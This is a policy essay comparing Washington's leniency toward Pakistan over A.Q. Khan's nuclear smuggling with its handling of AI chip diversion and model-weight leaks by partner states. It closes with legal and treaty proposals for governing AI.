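The proposal probably made too many demands to succeed. The second and third would have required Pakistan to help block its own nuclear purchases, which an American official said it would never do. A demand for Khan alone would have had a better chance. The offer of a lasting waiver was the most useful part of the proposal, because it addressed one of Pakistan's reasons for hiding Khan. If he had said that an officer approved the transfer of a bomb design to Libya, Pakistan could have lost its existing waiver. Congress would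 have had to approve a lasting one, and some members would have objected to forgiving an offence before they knew its extent.

The fourth option, sanctions, needed no new law. Bush could have stopped waiving them, or Congress could have refused to renew the exemptions it granted each year, but neither had shown any interest in doing so. Sanctions would have put more counterterrorism help at risk than the other options, and their record was poor. Most American aid to Pakistan stopped in 1990, and Khan made many of his known deliveries during the following decade. But Washington had little left to withhold in those years, whereas in 2004 it was providing aid, reimbursements and arms.

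### Could Pakistan have turned the pressure round?

The third option involved what the report called a "potentially risky test of wills", because Musharraf could hold back against al-Qaeda until he got the aircraft. According to the report, he may have been trying this in December 2004, when he blamed American forces for losing bin Laden's trail.

The researchers still thought withholding the aircraft might be the least risky way to pressure Pakistan. On 22 February 2005, Dawn reported this conclusion from an earlier edition. The administration announced the sale about a month later.

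Musharraf had much to lose in such a contest. The reimbursements covered a large share of his army's costs and would have stopped if the operations did. The army was also his main source of power, and its officers wanted the F-16s. But he could have slowed cooperation by delaying an arrest or withholding a tip, and Washington might not have noticed. This was a more realistic danger than an open break.

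Musharraf's political position was the best argument for caution. In a March 2004 survey that the report cites, 86 per cent of Pakistanis viewed him favourably, but 65 per cent also said they supported bin Laden. Musharraf could have lost some of his popularity by handing Khan, a national hero, to American interrogators. But most analysts expected the army to go on running the country if Musharraf fell, and possibly to impose martial law if he died violently. American officials worried about who would control Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but it would probably have been the army, which controlled them already.

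Pakistan did later retaliate against the United States over a different dispute. In November 2011 American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at a border post, and Pakistan closed the supply routes to Afghanistan for seven months. US defense secretary Leon Panetta told senators that the closure was costing about $100 million a month. During the closure, the United States supplied some 90,000 troops in Afghanistan by air and through Russia and Central Asia.

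That northern route did not exist in 2004, so a closure then would have been more dangerous, although the American force was less than a quarter of its later size. But a dispute over aircraft sales would have given Pakistan much less reason to close the roads than the deaths of 24 soldiers did. When President Donald Trump suspended most security aid to Pakistan in January 2018, the routes stayed open.

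### How the judgement changed

The 9/11 Commission made the best-known case for Musharraf in its July 2004 report. It called him "the best hope for stability in Pakistan and Afghanistan" and urged Washington to make promises it was prepared to keep for years. It believed that Pakistanis remembered earlier American withdrawals and would not take risks for a partner they expected to leave. The commission's support was conditional on Pakistan's leaders making difficult choices of their own, but it was thinking mainly of extremism. It discussed Khan's smuggling separately, and its recommendations there did not single out Pakistan.

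Others disputed this at the time. One specialist told a Senate hearing that July that Musharraf was a "marginal satisfier", who would do only the minimum expected of him. If so, Washington could have got more from him by demanding more, but the administration never made access to Khan a requirement. Ashley Tellis, who had worked on Bush's National Security Council, told The Washington Times (2004) that the administration wanted to use F-16s to thank Musharraf and encourage him. He called the strategy risky because it could reinforce the behaviour Washington wanted to change, including "sheltering the Taliban".

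In their memoirs, American officials judged the handling of the network more favourably than the partnership with Pakistan. George Tenet, the CIA director when Khan was pardoned, counted Khan's exposure among his agency's successes in his 2007 memoir. Bush wrote in *Decision Points* (2010) that Musharraf "either would not or could not fulfill all his promises" on terrorism. Robert Gates, defense secretary under Bush and Obama, admitted in *Duty* (2014) that he had defended Pakistan in public partly to protect the supply line from Karachi, although he knew the country was "really no ally at all". Gates was describing events of 2010, but his account shows that officials sometimes praised Pakistan for reasons other than its conduct, which is grounds for discounting some of the praise for Musharraf in 2004.

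Historians of the network have been harsher. In *Deception* (2007), Adrian Levy and Catherine Scott-Clark argued that successive American governments had known about Pakistan's nuclear trade and hidden it to protect the alliance, and that 2004 continued this pattern. David Albright made a more practical complaint in *Peddling Peril* (2010), which treated the illicit nuclear trade as a danger that had outlasted Khan's removal. His book supports the view that investigators still needed to know what Khan had done, and that Pakistan's help to the CIA against al-Qaeda was no substitute for telling them.

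Pakistan's counterterrorism help also looked less valuable over time. Kronstadt (2007), in *Pakistan and Terrorism*, reported that American policy since 2001 had had "meaningful successes" but had not neutralised anti-Western militants in Pakistan or done enough to stabilise Afghanistan. In May 2011, American commandos found bin Laden in Abbottabad, in a house less than a mile from Pakistan's military academy. A Pakistani commission's leaked report dated his arrival there to August 2005, five months after the F-16 decision. It blamed negligence and incompetence throughout the government and did not entirely rule out that someone had helped him. American officials said they had found no evidence that Pakistan's senior leaders knew he was there.

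In September 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that the Haqqani network was "a veritable arm" of Pakistan's main intelligence service. Fair wrote that the United States had by then provided about $21 billion in aid and reimbursements over a decade. She described the military and intelligence cooperation as "in tatters" and said Pakistanis were more anti-American than ever.

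The discovery of bin Laden in Abbottabad made the whole partnership look foolish, but it is limited evidence about the decision on Khan, because nobody in Washington knew in 2004 where bin Laden would be found. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed also remained in American custody regardless of what Pakistan did later. Pakistan's sheltering of the Taliban is stronger evidence against the decision, because Tellis and others were describing it before the administration agreed to sell the F-16s. Officials who defended leniency as necessary to secure Pakistan's help knew that they were getting only part of the help they wanted.

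### What were the stopped sales worth?

Stopping Khan's sales was a large gain. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges from his network, and a working plant of that size could have made enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs a year. Shutting down that supplier arguably did as much for American security as arresting any terrorist.

But most of that gain was secure before the pardon. The seizure of the BBC China and Libya's decision to disarm ended the Libyan project in 2003. Musharraf deserves credit for confining Khan, but he could hardly have let Khan resume sales once Libya had named him and foreign intelligence services were watching. Even without an American concession, Pakistan had strong reasons to keep him confined, since another sale might have brought the sanctions Musharraf had worked to escape.

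So the early arrests and the end of the Libyan project did not result from leniency. Leniency probably did make Musharraf's position easier in the weeks after the confession, when he faced accusations at home of humiliating Khan to please Washington. That was a reasonable ground for leniency in February 2004, but it became weaker over the following months as his immediate difficulty eased and the questions about other customers remained open.

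### Was quiet pressure available?

Washington could have secretly offered Pakistan the F-16s in exchange for access to Khan, without threatening the aid or the reimbursements. The Congressional Research Service thought this kind of secret bargain was the most promising. American specialists could, for example, have questioned Khan at his house, with Pakistani officers present, only about his dealings with other countries, which would have kept Pakistan's own arsenal out of the discussion. These terms would also have limited what he could say about the generals. That was a real drawback, but the United States did not need that information to search for an unknown customer.

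If the administration instead traded the F-16s for the centrifuge parts that Pakistan sent abroad for testing, it made a poor bargain. On 17 March, eight days before the sale was announced, Rice said publicly that the United States had "good cooperation with Pakistan" on Khan's network, as Boese reported. After that, it would have been awkward to withhold the aircraft until Pakistan cooperated more.

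Twenty House members from both parties wrote to Bush on 23 March to oppose the F-16 sale. They argued that Pakistan wanted the planes to use against India, not terrorists. This was a good reason to use the sale as a bargaining tool, since a delay would have done little harm in the tribal areas. Musharraf might still have refused to produce Khan, and he might have done less against al-Qaeda for a time.

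The sale was delayed anyway. An earthquake killed tens of thousands of people in northern Pakistan in October 2005, and Musharraf postponed the purchase to pay for relief. The administration did not formally notify Congress until 28 June 2006, 15 months after the announcement. It could have used that time to ask for Khan.

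## How has Washington treated partner states through which AI chips are diverted?

The United States has prosecuted smugglers and blacklisted companies, but there is no sign that by late November 2026 it had penalised a partner government for letting AI chips reach China. It came closest with a rule that took effect on 19 November. American exporters now need a licence to send the most advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary.

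### Why the chips are controlled

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make them. In 2022 the United States banned exports of high-end chips to China because it feared the Chinese military would use them.

A seller now needs a licence from the Commerce Department to send such chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong, even from a third country. The rules cover goods that could add significantly to another country's military strength or help it get nuclear weapons, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

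### How a diversion works

That announcement, from March 2026, concerned Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Prosecutors charged a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other men with conspiring to send the company's servers to China. Supermicro was not charged and said the alleged conduct broke its rules, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026).

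Prosecutors allege that the scheme began with brokers who had customers in China. A company in South-East Asia ordered the servers and claimed in false documents that it would use them itself. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. To satisfy inspectors, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas, and used some of them in a company audit in August 2025 and in a Commerce Department inspection.

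The South-East Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors gave a value for only one diversion, of at least $510 million in servers between late April and mid-May 2025, though some news reports treated the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, identified the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named China's Alibaba as one of the final customers. Alibaba denied any business ties with OBON or Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. If Bloomberg is right, this case has a closer link to a partner government than the others, but that link does not show that Thai officials knew where the servers went.

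A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on servers in another country. This has generally been legal because American rules mainly control where a chip is shipped. Inspectors in Malaysia might therefore find every imported chip in its proper place while a Chinese customer was using them all. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

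### Other prosecutions, and the number of chips

In a smaller case that also involved Thailand, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English in March 2026 with using the names of Thai companies to buy servers for China. English allegedly ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, 600 of them with controlled chips, and certified that they were not going to China. Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026) reports that the supplier became suspicious during a compliance review, when it noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and found it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied into the emails.

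On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, a Californian computer dealer. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork and shipped through third countries. Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that the route ran through Malaysia and Singapore, and that two Malaysian shipping companies paid his firm more than $176 million in ten months of 2024.

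At least one American case has ended in convictions. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in June 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The court cases account for far fewer. Lui allegedly paid about $280,000 a server in one order, and such servers usually hold eight chips. At that price, the $510 million in the Supermicro case and the $300 million in Lui's would have bought roughly 23,000 chips over about three years. Either most smuggling goes undetected or the middle estimate is too high, and there isn't enough public evidence to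 tell which.

### Singapore: fraud charges and an unanswered request

Singapore took more legal action than any other partner government, but under its own laws. Its Ministry of Home Affairs wrote in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". Singapore instead prosecutes people for lying to the companies that sold them the servers.

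The largest case concerns the Aperia Group, whose executives allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the final user. Prosecutors first brought charges in February 2025, and by July 2026 they had charged four people and four companies. The police blocked the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. On 12 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over two more firms that had bought 917 servers from Aperia. The servers were worth more than $100 million, and Shi is due back in court on 4 January 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*.

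Fraud is easier to prove than smuggling, because prosecutors only need to show that the buyer lied and don't have to trace the servers to China. Singapore's authorities believe the servers went to Malaysia but have not established whether they stayed there.

Singapore also investigated Megaspeed, a local cloud computing company that reportedly bought $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026. The police started in February 2025, and the ministry said no other country had asked them to. American authorities had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, but Singapore said it learned of their interest only on 24 June 2025, when Commerce Department officials inspected the company. The police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, the same day and took her passport.

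The police then needed records from Supermicro, which the ministry said gave "limited cooperation". Singapore asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and several more times from September, but said it had received little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Huang over false declarations. They gave her a warning for providing inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

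Singapore published this account on 12 November 2026, after press reports that American agencies suspected Huang of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation groundless, and Singapore said it had not investigated her for espionage. Singapore had an interest in shifting blame to Washington, but the account names the agencies its government approached and gives dates, so American officials could easily contradict it if it were false. Musharraf had likewise complained that Washington held back what it knew about Khan.

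Critics in Congress had suspected Singapore partly because it accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in one financial year, a figure based on where customers were billed. A Singaporean minister told Parliament that goods physically delivered there made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Companies that pay through Singapore and install their servers elsewhere can explain most of the gap.

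### Malaysia: new permits and conflicting statements

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its export control law, the Strategic Trade Act 2010, to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Importing the chips still requires no permit, so officials have to use customs records and inspections to find out afterwards whether a company has kept the ones it imported.

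Malaysia's government was less clear about whether it was investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. On 10 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry had opened no investigation because it had seen no evidence of a breach of Malaysian law. The New York Times had reported a year earlier that Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Three days after Johari's remarks, the ministry said it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips and that it "has never cleared" either company, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Megaspeed had claimed in December 2025 that inspections by the ministry, the Commerce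 Department and Nvidia had found nothing illegal.

The home minister then disclosed that the police had been investigating the use of Malaysia as a transit point since April 2025. He would not say whether they had found evidence of diversion or whether Megaspeed was a target (Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*). The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left the country (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*).

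The statements are consistent if the police were investigating the general trade and the trade ministry had not yet looked at Speedmatrix. But they also show that the government acted on Speedmatrix only after the case had become an international scandal. Anwar may be right about the hardware, in which case Chinese customers might have been using the chips remotely without breaking Malaysian or American law.

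### Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates

Taiwan had the same legal difficulty as Singapore. Re-exporting chips to China is not a crime under Taiwanese law, but investigators searched Supermicro's offices in June (Zafar, *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices*, 2026). In August prosecutors indicted nine people for allegedly forging documents to hide exports of AI servers to China. Those indicted reportedly included a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees (Slashdot, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*, 2026).

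The United Arab Emirates, where Khan's network had its warehouse, responded to American suspicion mainly by negotiating. None of the large prosecutions described above involved a route through the Emirates. Washington worried that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company with past ties to Chinese firms, might share its chips or the work it did on them. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

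The Gulf states accepted conditions before receiving the chips, while Singapore and Malaysia faced questions after the chips had arrived. The Gulf terms give Washington more leverage, since it can refuse the next shipment. But the terms are not fully public, so outsiders cannot check how strict they are.

### How the American tools changed

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy chips freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could buy none. Most others, including Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and the UAE, could buy only a limited number. The limits applied to whole countries, whether or not their governments had done anything wrong.

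The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department objected that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". That same month, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location and require sellers to report any that turned up in the wrong place. The proposal would make enforcement depend less on partner governments, because a missing chip could be noticed without a local police investigation.

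Washington also began allowing more chip sales to China itself. In 2025 it let Nvidia sell some lower-tier chips there in return for a 15 per cent commission. In January 2026 it approved sales of the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip, with conditions, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. These decisions weakened the American case against its partners, since it is hard to ask Malaysia to police chips that the United States is willing to license for China. However, the most advanced chips remained banned, and licensing lets Washington choose the buyers and set conditions, which it cannot do when chips are smuggled.

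The Commerce Department's main tool against companies is the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that need a licence to receive American goods. The department added no companies to the list for more than a year after October 2025. It held off listing more than 100 Chinese companies flagged as security risks while the administration tried to avoid a dispute with Beijing, according to a Reuters report carried by Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*. This restraint protected China, the destination of the chips, more than it protected any partner state.

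Pressure over Megaspeed ended the pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had not listed the company, and on 23 November 2026 it did. The order covered seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and the department will normally refuse their applications. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the order cites a "significant risk" of diversion without claiming that any took place. This low standard of proof let Washington act before the Singaporean or Malaysian investigations finished.

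Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argued that the listing would have almost no effect. The Commerce Department had left out a designation that would extend the listing to foreign-made goods, and most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware replied in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the listing does matter for those chips, because a company that might have obtained a licence would now almost certainly be refused one.

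### Is the five-country rule a penalty on states?

The licensing rule of 19 November 2026 is the measure that could best be called a penalty on partner states. It applies to companies because of the country they are in, and three of the five countries it covers appear in the smuggling cases. In January 2025, US lawmakers had urged a similar measure, strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China, according to Head Topics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*.

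But a licence requirement lacks most features of a sanction. It does not ban chip exports or affect aid, arms sales or other trade, and Washington can impose it without finding that a government did anything wrong. Because American companies are exempt, Google or Microsoft can still fill data centres in Malaysia with the newest chips, which keeps much of the investment coming. The burden falls on local cloud companies, including those that have never smuggled anything.

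The rule is mainly a precaution, with a punitive side effect. It could become a penalty if the Commerce Department refused licences in one country until its government prosecuted someone or opened its records. The rule had been in force for less than a week when the department listed Megaspeed, which was too little time to show how officials would use it.

Washington can restrict AI chip exports to a whole country without accusing its rulers of anything. In Pakistan's case, the law allowed penalties against a state only after a presidential finding, which Bush never made. Country-wide restrictions make it easier to act against a friendly state, but a careful government gets little credit for its efforts. Singapore had charged nine people and companies by the time the rule took effect, not counting the two firms added that month, yet it faced the same requirement as Malaysia, which had announced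 no charges in the Speedmatrix case.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The January 2025 rule included the first American export control on model weights, a licence requirement for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. When the Commerce Department withdrew the rule, it announced no replacement for this requirement.

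Since then, the protection has come mostly from general law. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 punishes the theft of trade secrets, more heavily when the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. Export rules can also restrict any form of help with weapons or military intelligence. Neither requires a partner country to guard weights that an American company stores there.

Most publicly documented cases do not involve the secret weights of a leading model. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. A month later Anthropic, an American AI developer, accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on its model's answers, which passes on some of a model's abilities without its weights. In 2023 the weights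 of Meta's LLaMA model appeared online about a week after the company began giving them to approved researchers. Meta could not recall the copies, and no government tried to treat the leak as an export offence.

Smuggled hardware is easier to trace than stolen model weights and slower to do harm. A server weighs many kilograms, crosses a border with paperwork and can be in only one place at a time. Smugglers have to keep buying more, and Nvidia says it provides no support for diverted systems. Weights can be copied while the owner keeps the original, so the company may not know that they have been stolen. Even if a government arrests the person responsible, it cannot be sure that it has recovered every copy. The IAEA had the same problem with the bomb designs on the Tinners' computers.

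Chip controls still limit what a thief can do with stolen weights, because the largest models need expensive servers to run and many more to serve a large number of users. Diverted chips and copied weights are therefore more dangerous together than separately, and a country that hosts large data centres for foreign companies may have both.

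## What does the Khan case imply for partners who shelter those who leak AI capabilities?

The Khan case suggests that a partner state can expect leniency over an AI leak if the United States needs its help badly enough. There is weaker evidence that such leniency encourages other leaks. The case more clearly supports the view that Washington should secure the right to question suspects before a leak happens, because afterwards the partner has strong reasons to refuse.

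### The argument and its weak points

The argument from Khan to AI runs as follows:

1. The United States excused Pakistan because it needed Pakistan's help.
2. Other governments noticed.
3. Rules enforced in this way deter less and look unfair.
4. Controls on AI will face the same temptation.

If all four are true, partner states will police AI leaks less carefully than they would if they expected a penalty.

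Pakistan made the decision to pardon Khan, but Washington excused its refusal to let anyone question him and its failure to give a full account of his sales. Washington had made allowances for friends before. *Friendly Proliferation*, a study by the think tank CSIS, describes how Henry Kissinger and other officials tacitly accepted Israel's undeclared bomb to keep a key partner. *The Reputation for Restraint* (Bélanger, 2018) found leniency towards allies mainly between the 1950s and the 1970s and a stricter policy since, which would make Pakistan's treatment in 2004 an exception. *Regime type and US response to nuclear weapons programs* (Shymanska, 2018) defends leniency towards democratic partners as strategy rather than a double standard. That defence fits India better than Pakistan, which was ruled by a general when Khan confessed.

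Other governments noticed how Pakistan was treated. Within three months of the pardon, India's ambassador alluded to it at the UN Security Council. It is less clear what other governments concluded. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) described two complaints about the NPT, neither of them about Pakistan. Washington objected that Iran and North Korea had gone unpunished, and many states without nuclear weapons objected that the nuclear powers had not disarmed.

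Some evidence suggests that governments learn from how Washington treats others. According to a summary of Peterson's *Sending a Message* (2013), states threatened with American sanctions judge the threat partly by what happened to other states that resisted. But the United States never threatened Pakistan with sanctions over Khan and then backed down, so the finding applies only loosely. Scholars also disagree about how much one episode affects the next. In an exchange on War on the Rocks, a foreign policy website, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argued that a country's past behaviour can shape leaders' estimates of its resolve even when those leaders never mention that behaviour. If so, the lack of any document citing Khan as a precedent is only weak evidence that the case had no influence. Few governments, however, could offer what Pakistan offered in 2004, and the rest would be unwise to expect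 the same treatment.

### Does leniency weaken compliance?

The most relevant statistical study is Jeffrey Kaplow's *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (2014). Kaplow reasons that many states keep an agreement only while enough others do, so news of violations should produce more violations. He tested this on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five recognised nuclear powers. For each country and year, he compared the change in the number of violators over three years with whether the country had a weapons programme. He estimates that one extra violator roughly doubled the odds that a country had a programme, though those odds were low to begin with.

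This is only indirect evidence about Pakistan. Kaplow counted violations without measuring whether anyone punished them, and he left out states outside the treaty. Growing insecurity in a region could also push several neighbours towards the bomb at once, although he controlled for recent wars and nuclear-armed rivals.

Kaplow also found that the number of violators had no significant effect when few members accepted full inspections. He reasons that governments learn little from a clean record if nobody is looking for violations. AI has no inspectors. If the pattern carries over to AI, which is an inference, one publicly excused leak would do less damage than an excused breach of the NPT, because governments would already assume that others were cheating.

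*The secret success of nonproliferation sanctions* supports the claim about deterrence more directly. It argues that American sanctions since the late 1970s have rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way, but have deterred states from starting one because leaders believed the threat. On that view, each exception weakens deterrence in a way nobody can see, because governments make these decisions in secret. Yet there is no sign that states have rushed to exploit Pakistan's example. *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023) noted that Washington had not had to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons since the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. That observation covers states building their own bombs, and a secret sale might not have come to light.

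The charge of unfairness is easier to support. Kaplow found in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* that states seeking nuclear weapons were less likely to face sanctions or attack if they belonged to more nonproliferation agreements. This pattern partly rewards good conduct, but Pakistan belonged to neither the NPT nor the NSG and was spared anyway. Governments that had accepted the rules therefore had good reason to feel that membership had earned them nothing.

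### Will AI controls face the same temptation?

Other interests already shape US controls on AI chips, though those interests are more often commercial than military. The Trump administration withdrew country-wide chip limits partly to avoid offending dozens of governments, and the five-country licensing rule exempts American companies. Dalton (2026) describes pressures pushing the United States and its allies towards more transactional relationships, in which a government would find it natural to trade silence about a leak for something else.

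Fairness may also matter more for chips than it did for centrifuges. Countries in South-East Asia compete for data centres, so if Malaysia inspects them strictly and Thailand does not, some of the business may move to Thailand. Each government's willingness to enforce the rules therefore depends on whether its neighbours enforce them too, and Kaplow expects visible cheating to damage this kind of agreement.

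### Where the comparison holds

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the NPT and the IAEA one of the clearest historical analogues for governing advanced AI. The Khan case is a harder test of that analogy, because the leak came from a friendly state outside the treaty.

| Feature | Khan's network | AI | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the technology | A state laboratory guarded by the army | Mostly private companies | No: it is harder to blame the state for an employee's act |
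| Scarcity | Few people could design or build a centrifuge | Companies buy chips in bulk; few can train a leading model | Partly, for skills but not for chips |
| Copying | Easy for drawings, slow for machines | Easy for weights, very hard for chips | Yes, if drawings stand for weights and machines for chips |
| Origin | Dutch designs and mostly European suppliers | Mostly American designs | No: Washington has far more control over supply |
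| Rules | A treaty and inspectors, though Pakistan stayed outside | No AI treaty or inspectorate | Only for a state like Pakistan |

The bomb documents that Khan sold to Libya resemble model weights more closely than his centrifuges do. Western intelligence had time to follow the centrifuge parts and stop a ship carrying them, but nobody intercepted the documents, and stolen weights may not involve a shipment at all.

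Access to the suspect matters more in an AI leak than it did in Khan's case. Investigators learned much about Khan's network from Libya, Tahir and the Tinners, and a factory, a shipping agent and a bank all kept records. An engineer who sends a file to one buyer may be the only person besides the buyer who knows where it went. The company's computer logs could show that someone copied the file, but not what the recipient did with it.

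Control of chip designs gives the United States leverage over its AI partners that it lacked over Pakistan. Washington could not have cut off Pakistan's centrifuge suppliers, most of whom were in Europe, so it had to use aid and aircraft instead. It can refuse a partner its next shipment of chips, which is quicker and bears directly on the problem. But a partner that makes something the American industry cannot do without would also have leverage. Restricting the chip trade to punish Taiwan, for example, would also hurt the United States.

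### When is a state responsible for a leak?

American officials asked whether Pakistan's leaders had approved Khan's sales, but international law uses a different test. Under Article 2 of the UN International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state commits a wrong when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often treat them as a statement of existing law.

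Attribution determines which acts count as the state's. Under Articles 4 and 5, a state is responsible for its own organs and for bodies that exercise governmental authority. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their powers or disobey orders, provided they act in an official capacity. The commentary excludes officials' purely private acts. Article 8 covers private people acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, a private act becomes the state's if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own.

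In Khan's case, these rules were less favourable to Pakistan than Washington's test. The head of a state laboratory who ships centrifuges from its stock is arguably acting in his official capacity, even if the generals don't know about it. Cash deliveries to an apartment in Dubai and orders for parts from a Malaysian factory look more like private business.

Even so, attributing Khan's sales to Pakistan would not have been enough to hold it responsible under international law. *State responsibility*, a legal textbook chapter, explains that the rules take effect when a state breaches an existing obligation. Pakistan had never promised under the NPT not to sell centrifuges, and Resolution 1540 was adopted after Khan's pardon.

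Due diligence concerns the state's own failure to prevent or respond to harm, whoever caused it. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships that struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known of the mines and gave no warning. In 1980, the court found that Iran had failed to protect the American embassy in Tehran from the militants who seized it. It treated the militants' acts as Iran's own from the point when Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation.

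A leak of AI capabilities usually cannot be attributed to the engineer's government. An engineer at a private company is not an organ of the state, and state ownership of a company does not by itself change this. A pardon probably would not change it either, because forgiving a theft is different from adopting it as the state's own act. Due diligence is a better basis for holding a government responsible, because it covers the government's own conduct, such as ignoring warnings or hiding the engineer from investigators.

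It is difficult to find a legal obligation that would require a partner to produce a suspected leaker. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law places duties on states, while private companies have no legal obligation to guard against AI as an existential threat. That may support a general duty to regulate, but a duty to produce a particular suspect would be hard to derive from it. A state could also argue that model weights able to help design a biological weapon already count as "related materials" under Resolution 1540. This reading is an inference, and it would not cover models whose main danger is hacking or military planning.

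### A Resolution 1540 for AI

A new rule could extend the duty of care in Resolution 1540 to AI. It might require states to:

- make it a crime to steal, sell or knowingly receive the unpublished weights of models above a set size;
- set security standards for companies that hold such weights, and check that they meet them;
- keep records of the most advanced chips, including who rents time on them;
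- tell affected states about a leak promptly, and let them question suspects;
- report to a committee with its own technical staff.

The first three duties correspond to Resolution 1540's rules on crimes, security and exports. The fourth goes further, because the resolution did not oblige anyone to share intelligence or produce a witness. The model-size threshold would supply the common definition that South Africa said the 2004 resolution lacked. The American rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, had such a threshold, but officials would have to revise any figure as smaller models improved.

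Published proposals address parts of this problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states cooperate against rogue actors by keeping chips with legitimate users, securing model weights and research, and building safeguards into models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to monitor members and a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict access to the most advanced chips for countries that don't join. The restriction would give countries a practical reason to join, which Resolution 1540 never did.

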